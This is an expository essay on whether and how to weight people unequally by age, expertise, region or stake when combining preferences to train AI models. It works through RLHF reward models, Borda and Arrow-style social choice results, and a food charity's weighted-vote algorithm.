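# Unequal weights for age, expertise and region when combining people's preferences about AI behaviour

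## How people's judgments come to shape AI behaviour, and why some would weight them

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text, and it picks up insults and falsehoods in the process. Its developer then trains it further to behave acceptably. Because people disagree about what is acceptable, the developer collects judgments from many contributors and combines them into one set of behaviours. Some people propose giving more weight to certain contributors, such as those who are young, expert, from a particular region, or more affected by the outcome.

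A weight is the number that multiplies a contributor's judgment before the judgments are summed. Influence is how much the contributor can change the result, and it isn't always proportional to weight. For example, three voters with weights of 49, 49 and 2 have equal influence under a simple majority, because any two of them can outvote the third.

### Comparisons and written rules

The more mechanical way people's judgments shape AI behaviour is through comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two replies, and picks the better reply. The developer gathers thousands of these choices and uses them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score, higher for replies that raters tend to choose. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty if it drifts too far from its starting point. This procedure is called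 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. The raters need not be human, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that preference data often rest on the judgments of other language models.

The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each reply $y$ gets a score $r(y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

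$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma(r(y) - r(z)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, the model gives each an even chance of being chosen, and if one leads by 2, its chance is about 88 per cent. For each comparison, training computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, and then adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen reply leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2, so adjusting the scores can reduce the loss much more in the second case.

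People's judgments also shape AI behaviour through written rules. OpenAI trains and evaluates its models against a public document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. The public contributes through feedback forms, published criticism and, in 2025, a survey of more than 1,000 people, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, after asking outside experts for comments. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that there were more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Claude then uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of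 possible replies, so written rules can also lead to comparisons, made by a model instead of a human rater.

Nobody has a numerical weight in that process, but some people still have more influence than others. A reviewer whose comment leads to a rewritten paragraph affects the result more than any number of users who were never consulted. Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author, told W Magazine in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that she hoped to consult as widely as possible, starting with the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States and then moving to other countries. An earlier place in that order works much like a greater weight, though a very rough one.

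### Where the number goes

With comparisons, the weight really is a number, and it sits in the loss. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, write the total as

$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \ell_{ij}\right)$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss on rater $i$'s $j$-th comparison, $N_i$ is how many comparisons that rater made, and $w_i$ is the rater's weight. A weight of 3 triples the pull of everything the rater chose. The division by $N_i$ is easy to overlook and matters just as much. Drop it, and someone who made 200 comparisons has twenty times the pull of someone who made 10, even if both have a weight of 1.

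Sana and colleagues explain that minimising the formula amounts to drawing raters at random, each with a probability proportional to their weight, and then drawing one of that rater's comparisons. Weighting therefore changes the mix of raters drawn, so that a rater with a weight of 2 appears twice as often as one with a weight of 1.

The crowd's decision still depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's judgments into one ranking, score or decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules, and its most famous result, Arrow's theorem, shows that no rule can meet a certain set of conditions all at once. Two rules can produce different results from the same judgments, as a small example shows.

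Suppose a user asks a chatbot which party to vote for. The chatbot could decline to choose (Decline), compare the parties' programmes (Compare), or name a party (Pick). Three raters rank these replies, from best to worst, as Decline, Compare, Pick, and two rank them as Compare, Pick, Decline.

**Pairwise majority** takes the replies two at a time and prefers the one with more support. Decline beats Compare by three to two, and beats Pick by the same margin, so Decline comes first. (The method does not always produce a ranking. If three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.)

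**The Borda rule** gives an option points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. With three replies, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Compare now comes first with 7 points, because nobody ranked it last, followed by Decline with 6 and Pick with 2.

### Why reward models follow Borda

A Bradley–Terry reward model that can give each reply any score ranks replies exactly as the Borda rule does. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

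The argument is short. Call a reply's win rate the share of contests it wins when a random rater compares it with a random alternative. That is its Borda score on a different scale: with five raters and two rivals there are ten possible contests, and Compare wins seven of them. At the lowest possible loss, nudging any one score up or down brings no improvement. Setting that derivative to zero gives, for each reply $y$,

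$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma(r(y)-r(z)) \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z)$$

The left side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict, and the right side is the win rate in the raters' judgments. The left side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by win rate.

For the voting question, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for Compare, 1.24 for Decline and 0 for Pick. The reward model so fitted predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer Compare to Decline, but 60 per cent actually prefer Decline.

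The effect of a weight depends on the rule used to combine preferences. The proof still holds if the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$ is replaced with the weighted share, so the reward model ranks by a weighted Borda score. If the three raters who like Decline each get a weight of 1.5, Decline overtakes Compare, by 9 points to 8.5. Under pairwise majority the same weights don't change the outcome, because those three raters were already winning. To change it, the other two raters would each need a weight above 1.5 while the three stayed at 1.

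Real pipelines depart from the theorem's ideal case in several ways. Some developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. In the example, this puts Decline back on top without any weights. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, adds that the effective Borda score depends on which raters see which pairs. A heavily weighted expert who never sees the political prompts has no direct vote on them.

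Real reward models also cannot score each reply independently, because one set of parameters has to score every reply to every prompt. For simple reward models with this restriction, theorists have constructed cases in which every rater prefers one reply but the fitted model scores the other higher. Weighted Borda is therefore a good guide to what weights do, but not an exact account of a deployed system. Small scoring errors can also matter, because, as Halpern and colleagues note, a slight gap in score can shift a large share of the language model's replies when later training optimises strongly for the score.

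### What unequal weights give up

Anonymity means that swapping two people's judgments leaves the result unchanged. For example, if Ana, one of the three raters who favour Decline, trades rankings with Ben, one of the two who favour Compare, the Borda totals under equal weights stay at 6 for Decline, 7 for Compare and 2 for the third option. If Ana alone has a weight of 3, Decline wins by 10 points to 9 before the trade, and Compare wins by 11 to 6 after it. The result changes even though the five rankings are the same, because it now depends on which person holds each ranking.

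Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that anonymity, the condition that swapping two people's votes doesn't change the result, excludes every form of weighted voting, however mild. They leave open whether this democratic norm should bind AI developers. Developers might want unequal weights because some raters may have more experience, and others may simply repeat what they heard from a colleague. Weights based on a recorded trait, such as age band, keep a weaker form of anonymity, because swapping the votes of two people in the same band still doesn't change the result.

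### Four reasons, and the weights they call for

Some would give more weight to people with a greater stake in the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score such information low. Most users gain a little, but a minority lose advice they need to afford college. If 80 per cent of raters are well-off, each of the others would need more than four times the weight of a well-off rater for the reward model to favour including the information.

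People's comparisons of replies don't show how much is at stake for each person. A choice made out of mild boredom looks the same as one on which someone's education depends. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only these choices can always identify which reply does more good on average, so the developer has to learn the stakes some other way. Asking people how much they care is risky because it encourages exaggeration, and the same researchers warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

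Some would give more weight to more competent raters because they are more often right. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each rater and increases the loss on comparisons where reliable raters agree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes smaller weights for raters who answer inconsistently. This makes good sense for a question about the correct dose of a medicine, but much less for the voting question, where a rater in the minority has not made a mistake. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws roughly the same distinction between using raters as evidence about a fact and giving them a say because of whom they represent, and counts disagreement as noise only if there was a right answer.

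One reason to weight people's judgments is to correct a skewed sample. Raters are usually whoever signed up, so the pool may not match the population. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the pool and 10 per cent of the population, giving its members a weight of roughly 2 restores its share. This doesn't require believing that they are wiser or more affected than others, and the weight would shrink to 1 if the group were recruited in proportion to its size.

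Some weights deliberately give small groups more than their population share in order to protect them. In a perfectly representative pool, a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population has 2 per cent of the weight, which is enough to decide only close contests. Coyne notes the view that minorities should have some influence even where their numbers would not earn it, and describes a 2024 training method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives priority to the groups whose preferences the model currently fits worst.

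These four arguments lead to different weights for the same person. Suppose wheelchair users are 1 per cent of the raters and 2 per cent of the population. Correcting the sample gives each of them a weight of about 2 on every prompt, while guaranteeing the group a tenth of the total weight requires about 11 each. An argument from stake supports a high weight on prompts about accessible travel, but no particular weight on prompts about tax law. Competence might justify a high weight for judging whether a route description is accurate, though only for raters who know the route. Coyne recommends using separate raters and methods for separate qualities, which would at least avoid using one weight for all four purposes. Coyne concedes that the separate scores must still be combined, and that step needs its own weights.

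A developer who finds unequal weights too contentious could set every weight to 1, but that is also a choice of weights. It accepts whatever mix of people the recruitment produced, and Sana and colleagues stress that such pools systematically over-represent some groups. If the loss simply adds up comparisons, equal weights also give more influence to people who complete more of them. Anyone screened out of the pool still has a weight of zero. Coyne recounts that for applicants to do the rating work on InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, agreeing with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time counted against them.

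## What Arrow's theorem and related results say about unequal weights

A developer who weights contributors unequally gives up anonymity, but this doesn't get around Arrow's theorem, because anonymity isn't one of the theorem's conditions.

Suppose three blocs of raters rank three possible replies, a, b and c. Members of the same bloc always agree on the ranking, so we can treat each bloc as a single contributor.

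| Bloc | Weight | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | a, b, c |
| Second | 0.35 | b, c, a |
| Third | 0.25 | c, a, b |

Under weighted pairwise majority, a beats b by 0.65 to 0.35, because the first and third blocs prefer a. Similarly, b beats c by 0.75 to 0.25, and c beats a by 0.60 to 0.40. These preferences form a cycle, so no reply beats both of the others.

Changing the weights doesn't remove the cycle as long as each bloc weighs less than one half, because two blocs agree against the third on every pair of options. Weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 still produce it. If one bloc weighs more than one half, the cycle disappears, but only because that bloc wins every contest and the other two blocs' votes have no effect.

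### What Arrow assumed

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered every rule that turns people's rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
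- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.

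With three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all five.

Non-dictatorship is a much weaker condition than anonymity. If one rater has a weight of 100 and a thousand others each have a weight of 1, a weighted majority vote violates anonymity but has no dictator, because the thousand can outvote the one. Dropping anonymity gives a developer more rules to choose from, but Arrow's theorem already covers those rules, so unequal weights don't escape it. The theorem doesn't support equal weights either, because rules with equal weights also fail to meet all of its conditions.

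### Why the theorem holds

The proof of Arrow's theorem relies mainly on independence. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) explains that independence means the rule splits into separate functions, one for each pair of options. The proof shows that these functions can combine into a ranking only if one person's preferences determine the result for every pair.

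A group can force x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them.

1. **Power over one pair spreads to every pair.** Suppose a group gets x above y even when everyone else prefers y. Let its members rank x, y, z, and let everyone else put y first and order x and z as they like. The collective ranking has x above y by supposition and y above z by unanimity, so it has x above z. The outsiders were free to order x and z either way, and independence makes their views on y irrelevant. The group can therefore force x over z, and the same argument, repeated, covers the other pairs.

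2. **Power shrinks to a smaller group.** Take a group of two or more people that can force every pair, and split it in two. Let the first part rank a, b, c, the second part b, c, a, and everyone outside c, a, b, as in the table. Both parts prefer b to c, so b goes above c. If a also goes above c, the first part has prevailed against everyone else, and by step 1 it can force every pair. If a doesn't go above c, then b, which is above c, must be above a. Only the second part wanted that, so the second part can force every pair.

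3. **One person is left.** By unanimity, the group of all contributors can force every pair. Keep splitting, and the power ends up with a single person, who is a dictator.

The argument does not involve weights. Livson and Prokopenko also prove the stronger result that a rule that meets every condition except the ban on cycles will, for some set of rankings, put all the options into one cycle. A developer using such a rule to compare ten replies could then learn nothing about which is best.

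### Giving up independence

Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson, which is that anyone who wants to combine rankings without dictators, oligarchies or vetoes has to weaken independence. Reward models already do this, since in the ideal case they follow the Borda rule. With the weights in the table, the weighted Borda scores are

$$a: 2(0.40) + 0.25 = 1.05, \qquad b: 0.40 + 2(0.35) = 1.10, \qquad c: 0.35 + 2(0.25) = 0.85$$

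and b wins. But if the developer deletes c, which came last, a beats b by 0.65 to 0.35. The result also flips if c stays and the second bloc merely moves it down, ranking b, a, c instead of b, c, a. Nobody has changed their mind about a and b, but a now wins by 1.40 to 1.10.

The textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a weaker form of independence that Borda does meet. It allows the group's ranking of a and b to depend on how each person orders them and how many options that person places between them. Weighted Borda meets it too, because each person affects the gap between the two options' scores in proportion to the distance between them in that person's ranking.

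Modest changes in the weights matter under Borda, though not under pairwise majority. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, a wins with 1.15 points to 1.05 for b and 0.80 for c. For these rankings, a finishes ahead of b exactly when the second bloc weighs less than one third. If that bloc's weight is 0.35, just above the threshold, an error of 0.02 in estimating its proper weight would be enough to change the winner.

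Giving up independence gives more influence to whoever picks the options. Suppose the language model that generates candidate replies produces two near-copies of c, and every bloc ranks them just below the original. With five replies, first place earns 4 points, and the scores become 2.85 for c, 2.60 for b and 1.85 for a. Reply c, which previously came last, now wins, although no rater's weight or opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, though the developer must then decide how to measure similarity.

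### With two options, anonymity matters

A choice between two options can't produce a cycle, and here dropping anonymity does make more rules available. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions. It must accept any combination of votes, satisfy anonymity, treat the two options alike, and ensure that a switch towards an option never hurts it and always breaks a tie in its favour. Weighted majorities can meet every condition except anonymity, so a developer with a yes-or-no question can choose among many weighted majority rules.

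The weights in the table add nothing here, though. As with the voters weighted 49, 49 and 2, any two blocs outvote the third.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proved that, in a choice between two options, the total benefit is greatest when each person's weight is proportional to their stake, meaning how much they gain from getting their way. Suppose one person would gain 3 and four others would gain 1 each. If the first person and one other want x, and the remaining three want y, then y wins by simple majority, for a total gain of 3. If votes are weighted by stake, x wins, for a total gain of 4.

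This assumes that somebody knows the stakes. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) studies groups whose members know their own stakes, while the designer knows only how likely each stake is. In its main example, two members will each either gain 10 from a reform or lose 100, with even odds, and a third will gain or lose 1. The best anonymous rule that only counts votes for and against requires unanimity, and its expected total gain is about 2.6. If the first two members decide instead, and the reform goes ahead only if both want it, the expected total gain is 5.

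An anonymous rule can also reach 5 if members report numbers. It approves the reform when all three reports are positive or when they are 10, 10 and −1. It also approves after two combinations that honest members would never report, which removes the incentive to lie. The rule names no one, but the first two members have more influence because only they ever honestly report a 10. Azrieli and colleagues point out that the designer must know the probabilities in advance. The advantage disappears if honesty has to be each member's best choice whatever the others report.

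### Weaker consistency creates vetoes

Another way to relax Arrow's conditions is to require only strict preferences to be transitive. If the collective prefers x to y and y to z, it must still prefer x to z. But ties need not be transitive, so x can tie with y, and y with z, while the collective prefers x to z. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every rule that meets this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions has an oligarchy, a group whose shared strict preferences become the collective's. Each member can also veto any strict collective preference that goes against their own.

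Weights can create an oligarchy when a supermajority is required. Suppose a reply beats another only with at least 0.70 of the weight, and otherwise the two tie. The first and second blocs together have 0.75, but neither reaches 0.70 with the third. The first two are therefore an oligarchy, and the third has no influence despite holding a quarter of the weight. Lowering the threshold to 0.62 makes the first and third blocs a winning pair too. Now a beats b and b beats c, but a only ties with c, so even the weaker form of consistency fails.

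### Weights and strategic voting

Raters may also misreport their rankings to get a better result. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to rules that pick a single winner, allow at least three options to win and accept all rankings. Under any such rule without a dictator, a rater can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. This theorem also doesn't require raters to have equal weight, only that none is a dictator, so it still applies when weights are unequal.

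Under weighted Borda, honest rankings elect b, the third bloc's last choice. If that bloc claims to rank a, c, b, then a wins by 1.30 to 1.10, and the bloc gets its second choice. The first bloc can also gain by misreporting its ranking. If members holding 0.10 of its 0.40 weight claim to rank b last, a wins with 1.05, against 1.00 for b and 0.95 for c. If the whole bloc does this, c wins with 1.25, which is the bloc's worst result.

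Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees distinguish between these two kinds of manipulation. They see little wrong with supporting a compromise that one prefers to the likely winner, as the third bloc does. They object to insincere manipulation, which seems to include ranking a rival last when one doesn't consider it the worst option.

Cheating is more tempting when a few people hold much of the weight. To change the winner, the people cheating in the first bloc must together hold more than 0.05 of the total weight. A single expert with a weight of 0.10 can do it alone, while a rater with a weight of 0.001 would have to organise dozens of others.

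Anonymity does matter in a recent result about rules that return a full ranking. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that people want the collective ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. With five or more options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four, no anonymous rule that respects unanimity can guarantee that voters never gain by misreporting their rankings. The proof was found by computer, and the smallest version that Lederer knows of uses about 200 combinations of rankings.

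If anonymity is not required, such rules exist, and some have no dictator. Weighted Borda is not such a rule. In the example, honest voting produces the ranking b, a, c, which disagrees with the third bloc's true preferences on all three pairs. By lying, the bloc changes the ranking to a, b, c, which disagrees with them on only two.

Contributors have less reason to lie if they rate a reply on a scale and the developer takes the median. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three raters whose honest ratings of a reply are 3, 6 and 6. The first rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. The median discourages lying as long as each rater only wants the final rating to be close to their honest one, and a weighted median has the same advantage.

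### Adding up utilities

Arrow used only rankings. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, or strength of preference, to another's. If the developer can compare strength of preference between people, the theorem no longer applies.

Suppose the first bloc scores a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0, the second at 0, 10 and 5, and the third at 2, 0 and 10, all on a common scale. The weighted totals are 4.5, 7.1 and 4.25, so b wins, and deleting c doesn't affect the other two totals. If the first bloc scored b at 1 instead of 9, a would win, even though every bloc would still rank the options in the same order.

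Amartya Sen, another economist, showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns even with scores if each person's scale is private, so that we can't tell whether one person's 10 means more than another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the impossibility can be avoided if we can compare any one of three things between people: their levels of welfare, the sizes of their gains and losses, or their positions relative to a common zero. To add up gains, a developer needs to compare their sizes, which requires choosing a common scale.

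The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns preferences over gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of a and a 50 per cent chance of c. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and so do the collective's. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the collective is too. Then the collective value of an option $x$ must be, up to a constant,

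$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i u_i(x)$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $w_i$ is a fixed weight. The reason is that the utility of a gamble, for each person and for the collective, is the average of the utilities of its outcomes. The indifference condition means that the collective value can depend only on the individual utilities, and the only way for one average to depend on others across all gambles is as a weighted sum. A further condition, that the collective agrees when some people prefer a gamble and nobody objects, allows all the weights to be positive.

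Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights satisfy it, and so do unequal weights such as 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, or 100 and 1. The weights are meaningless until someone fixes the units of each person's utility, because doubling a person's utilities and halving their weight leaves every total the same. People who think the young or experts should count double and people who disagree can therefore both accept the theorem.

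The premises are also disputed. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the expected-utility axioms to the collective. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and giving it to either would be equally good. The axioms then imply that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving it to the first patient, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. Sen, and later John Weymark, argued that Harsanyi's utilities only describe how people choose between gambles. They may not measure how well off anyone is, and if they don't, their sum doesn't measure total welfare.

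The indifference condition is less convincing when people disagree about facts. In a well-known example, two men prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Raters could likewise agree on a reply for reasons that can't all be true, and it isn't obvious that a developer should respect such agreement.

A sum also ignores how evenly benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. With equal weights, the two replies have the same total, but multiplying the utilities would favour the first. Choosing between such replies takes more than one comparison from each rater, though two are enough under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

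*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes the utilitarian approach but limits the harm to any individual or group. It assumes that each person's utility is a linear function of a fixed list of features, and maximises total welfare within those limits. It applies the method to real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot replies and trolley problems. In this kind of optimisation, a limit that changes the result works like extra weight for the protected group, but the developer chooses the maximum harm and the weight is calculated from it.

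### Do the theorems rule out alignment by human feedback?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem and a theorem of Sen's to AI systems meant to serve everyone. Mishra takes Arrow's theorem to show that no unique voting rule can train a model while treating all raters equally, and concludes from Sen's that a democratic process can't respect the private values of more than one person. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models "narrowly aligned to specific user groups".

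The first half of the argument conflates Arrow's theorem with the claim that there is no unique rule. Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions, but many rules meet four. Mishra illustrates the lack of a unique rule with the same three rankings as in the table above and weights of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Counting first choices makes b the winner. If we instead eliminate c, which has the fewest first choices, and transfer its support, a wins by 0.55 to 0.45. (Mishra's text swaps the two winners.) Two developers with identical raters could therefore train different models because they used different rules. This is a good reason to disclose the rule, but it doesn't show that either model is misaligned.

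Mishra grants in a footnote that non-dictatorship is a weak constraint and that democracy also requires equal weights. But Arrow's proof doesn't assume equal weights, so a developer who rejected them would face the same impossibility.

In Sen's theorem about rights, at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options, which amounts to an overwhelming weight on that pair alone. In Sen's example, Prude would most like nobody to read a scandalous novel, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle.

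Mishra's version has two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One rater ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist, and the other ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. This example doesn't produce a conflict, because the second rater's ranking is consistent with both of the rights Mishra assigns and with the one preference the raters share.

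Sen's theorem shows a conflict between individual rights and unanimous preferences, but the conflict depends on people caring about one another's private choices. A chatbot can give different users different replies, so a user who only wants to avoid certain language in their own conversations needn't clash with anybody. *Aggregation* points out that many preferences about AI concern other people, such as not wanting anyone to receive instructions for building a bomb. Sen's conflict can arise on those questions.

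There are several replies to the Arrow half of the argument, and unequal weights affect each of them differently.

**Restricted domains.** Majority voting works if people's rankings fit along a line, for example from the most cautious reply to the most forthcoming, and each person likes replies less the further they are from that person's favourite point. The rankings in the table can't fit on any line, because each reply is somebody's last choice and the middle reply on a line can't be anyone's last choice. If the third bloc ranked c, b, a instead, b would beat both rivals. When the rankings fit a line, the winner is the favourite of the weighted median rater, and a large enough weight moves the winner along the line without causing cycles. Deliberative polls provide some evidence that discussion brings people's rankings closer to this pattern. The pattern seems plausible for a question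 such as how cautious to be, but much less so for replies that differ in tone, politics and accuracy at once.

Arrow's theorem does not apply when people's scores are comparable. But the developer is then responsible for both the weights and the scales used to compare scores, and a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

When the weighted votes form a cycle, the model can vary its replies at random instead of following a single ranking. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average in pairwise votes. For the weights in the table, the probabilities are 50 per cent for a, 20 per cent for b and 30 per cent for c. Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries have almost the smallest possible worst-case loss of welfare when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the method uses only anonymous comparisons.

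However, it can respond strangely to weights. Moving 0.05 of the weight from the second bloc to the first, which was enough for a to win under Borda, changes the probabilities to 50, 10 and 40 per cent. The extra weight leaves the first bloc worse off, because its favourite is no more likely to be chosen than before and its least favourite has gained probability at the expense of its second choice.

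Mishra proposes building separate systems for separate groups, an option Conitzer and colleagues also consider. They warn that it can divide people unnecessarily, that a government may need one system for everybody, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict. Each group also has to settle its internal disagreements, so the same theorems apply within each group.

Halpern and colleagues describe a compromise in which a developer trains several reward models and draws on them in proportions that match the population's preferences. If the developer trained one model for each bloc and used it in proportion to the bloc's weight, users would see reply a 40 per cent of the time, b 35 per cent and c 25 per cent. Each bloc's influence would match its weight, and no bloc could gain by lying about its favourite. The drawback is that one reply in four would be c, even though blocs with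 three quarters of the weight prefer b to c.

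## A food charity whose stakeholders set one another's voting power

The theorems leave the weights open, so somebody has to choose them. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers let the staff, volunteers, donors and recipients of a Pittsburgh food charity build an algorithm together and decide how much each group's votes should count. The algorithm allocates food, but it combines people's judgments with a weighted Borda vote, the rule that reward models roughly follow.

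### The choice the charity faced

412 Food Rescue takes surplus food from grocers and other donors. When a donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. Lee and colleagues found that, as a result, 20 per cent of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations.

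The charity wanted software that would recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would favour organisations there. Sending food to poorer neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers and more work for the staff who recruit them.

### One model per person

The researchers built 23 models, each representing one participant (or, in one case, a couple who took part together). Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two randomly generated recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in such things as travel time, number of clients, neighbourhood poverty and weeks since the last donation. From the answers the researchers estimated how much person $i$ cared about each factor, and gave every possible delivery $x$ a score

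$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x$$

where $x$ lists the facts about the delivery and $\beta_i$ lists the importance that person $i$ attaches to each. The statistics resemble the Bradley–Terry model, except that the random variation in people's choices follows a bell curve. Unlike with an ordinary reward model, each person keeps a separate model, and the weights come in only when the models vote.

Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, then chose between it and the model fitted to their answers. Ten chose the model. On 50 fresh questions, the fitted models agreed with people's answers 83 per cent of the time on average, and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. One recipient representative preferred his rule, even though it matched 76 per cent of his answers and the model matched 90, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions. A staff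 member had written a rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her answers favoured short drives. She chose the model because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. Under the weights described below, her choice determined how roughly 15 of the 100 votes would be cast, more than all the donors had together.

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients. The software adds up the weighted Borda points and shows the top twelve to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), one of the project's researchers, argues for using Borda with predicted rankings because errors in the models are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true scores are far enough apart.

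Lee and colleagues also think it is virtually impossible to gain by lying, because the same model votes in many decisions that nobody can foresee. This argument is less convincing for recipient organisations, since a pantry employee who always favours recipients of the pantry's own size and poverty level would help the pantry in every vote.

### How the participants chose the weights

The researchers asked participants, first in a workshop and later in interviews, whether every group's opinion should count equally. All but one said a group's weight should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the weights participants proposed for each group, gave the group that many votes out of 100, and divided those votes evenly among its members.

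| Group | Models | Share of votes if all models counted equally | Votes the group received | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 13% | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11 | 1.8 |

Each staff member therefore had more than eight times the voting weight of a donor. Recipients had more votes than volunteers as a group but slightly fewer per person, because eight recipients had joined and only six volunteers had.

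Thirteen of 15 participants gave the staff the most weight. Only three staff members took part, so at least ten people outside the staff agreed. They cited the staff's competence, since the staff run the operation and know the whole system. Fourteen of 15, including the donors themselves, put donors last or joint last because a donor's involvement ends once the food leaves the building. Participants valued recipients' opinions because recipients have to accept the food, and they valued volunteers' opinions because volunteers deal with both ends of the delivery.

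The donors accepted a low weight, which counts in favour of these weights. But an average of 15 opinions is a weak basis for them. Averaging also gave each respondent an equal say in setting the unequal weights, without settling who should decide how much say each respondent gets. There is still no standard method, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) lists how to assess stakeholders' relative importance as an open question. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for sharing out a budget, also lets participants vote on weights, but these apply to shared values, such as curiosity, and to the balance between those values and individual votes, so nobody has to say that another participant should count for less.

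The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that they generally don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. One of the eight worked at an animal shelter and so had three votes. If weight depended on how much a person stands to gain or lose, the people who rely on the food would have a strong claim to the most weight.

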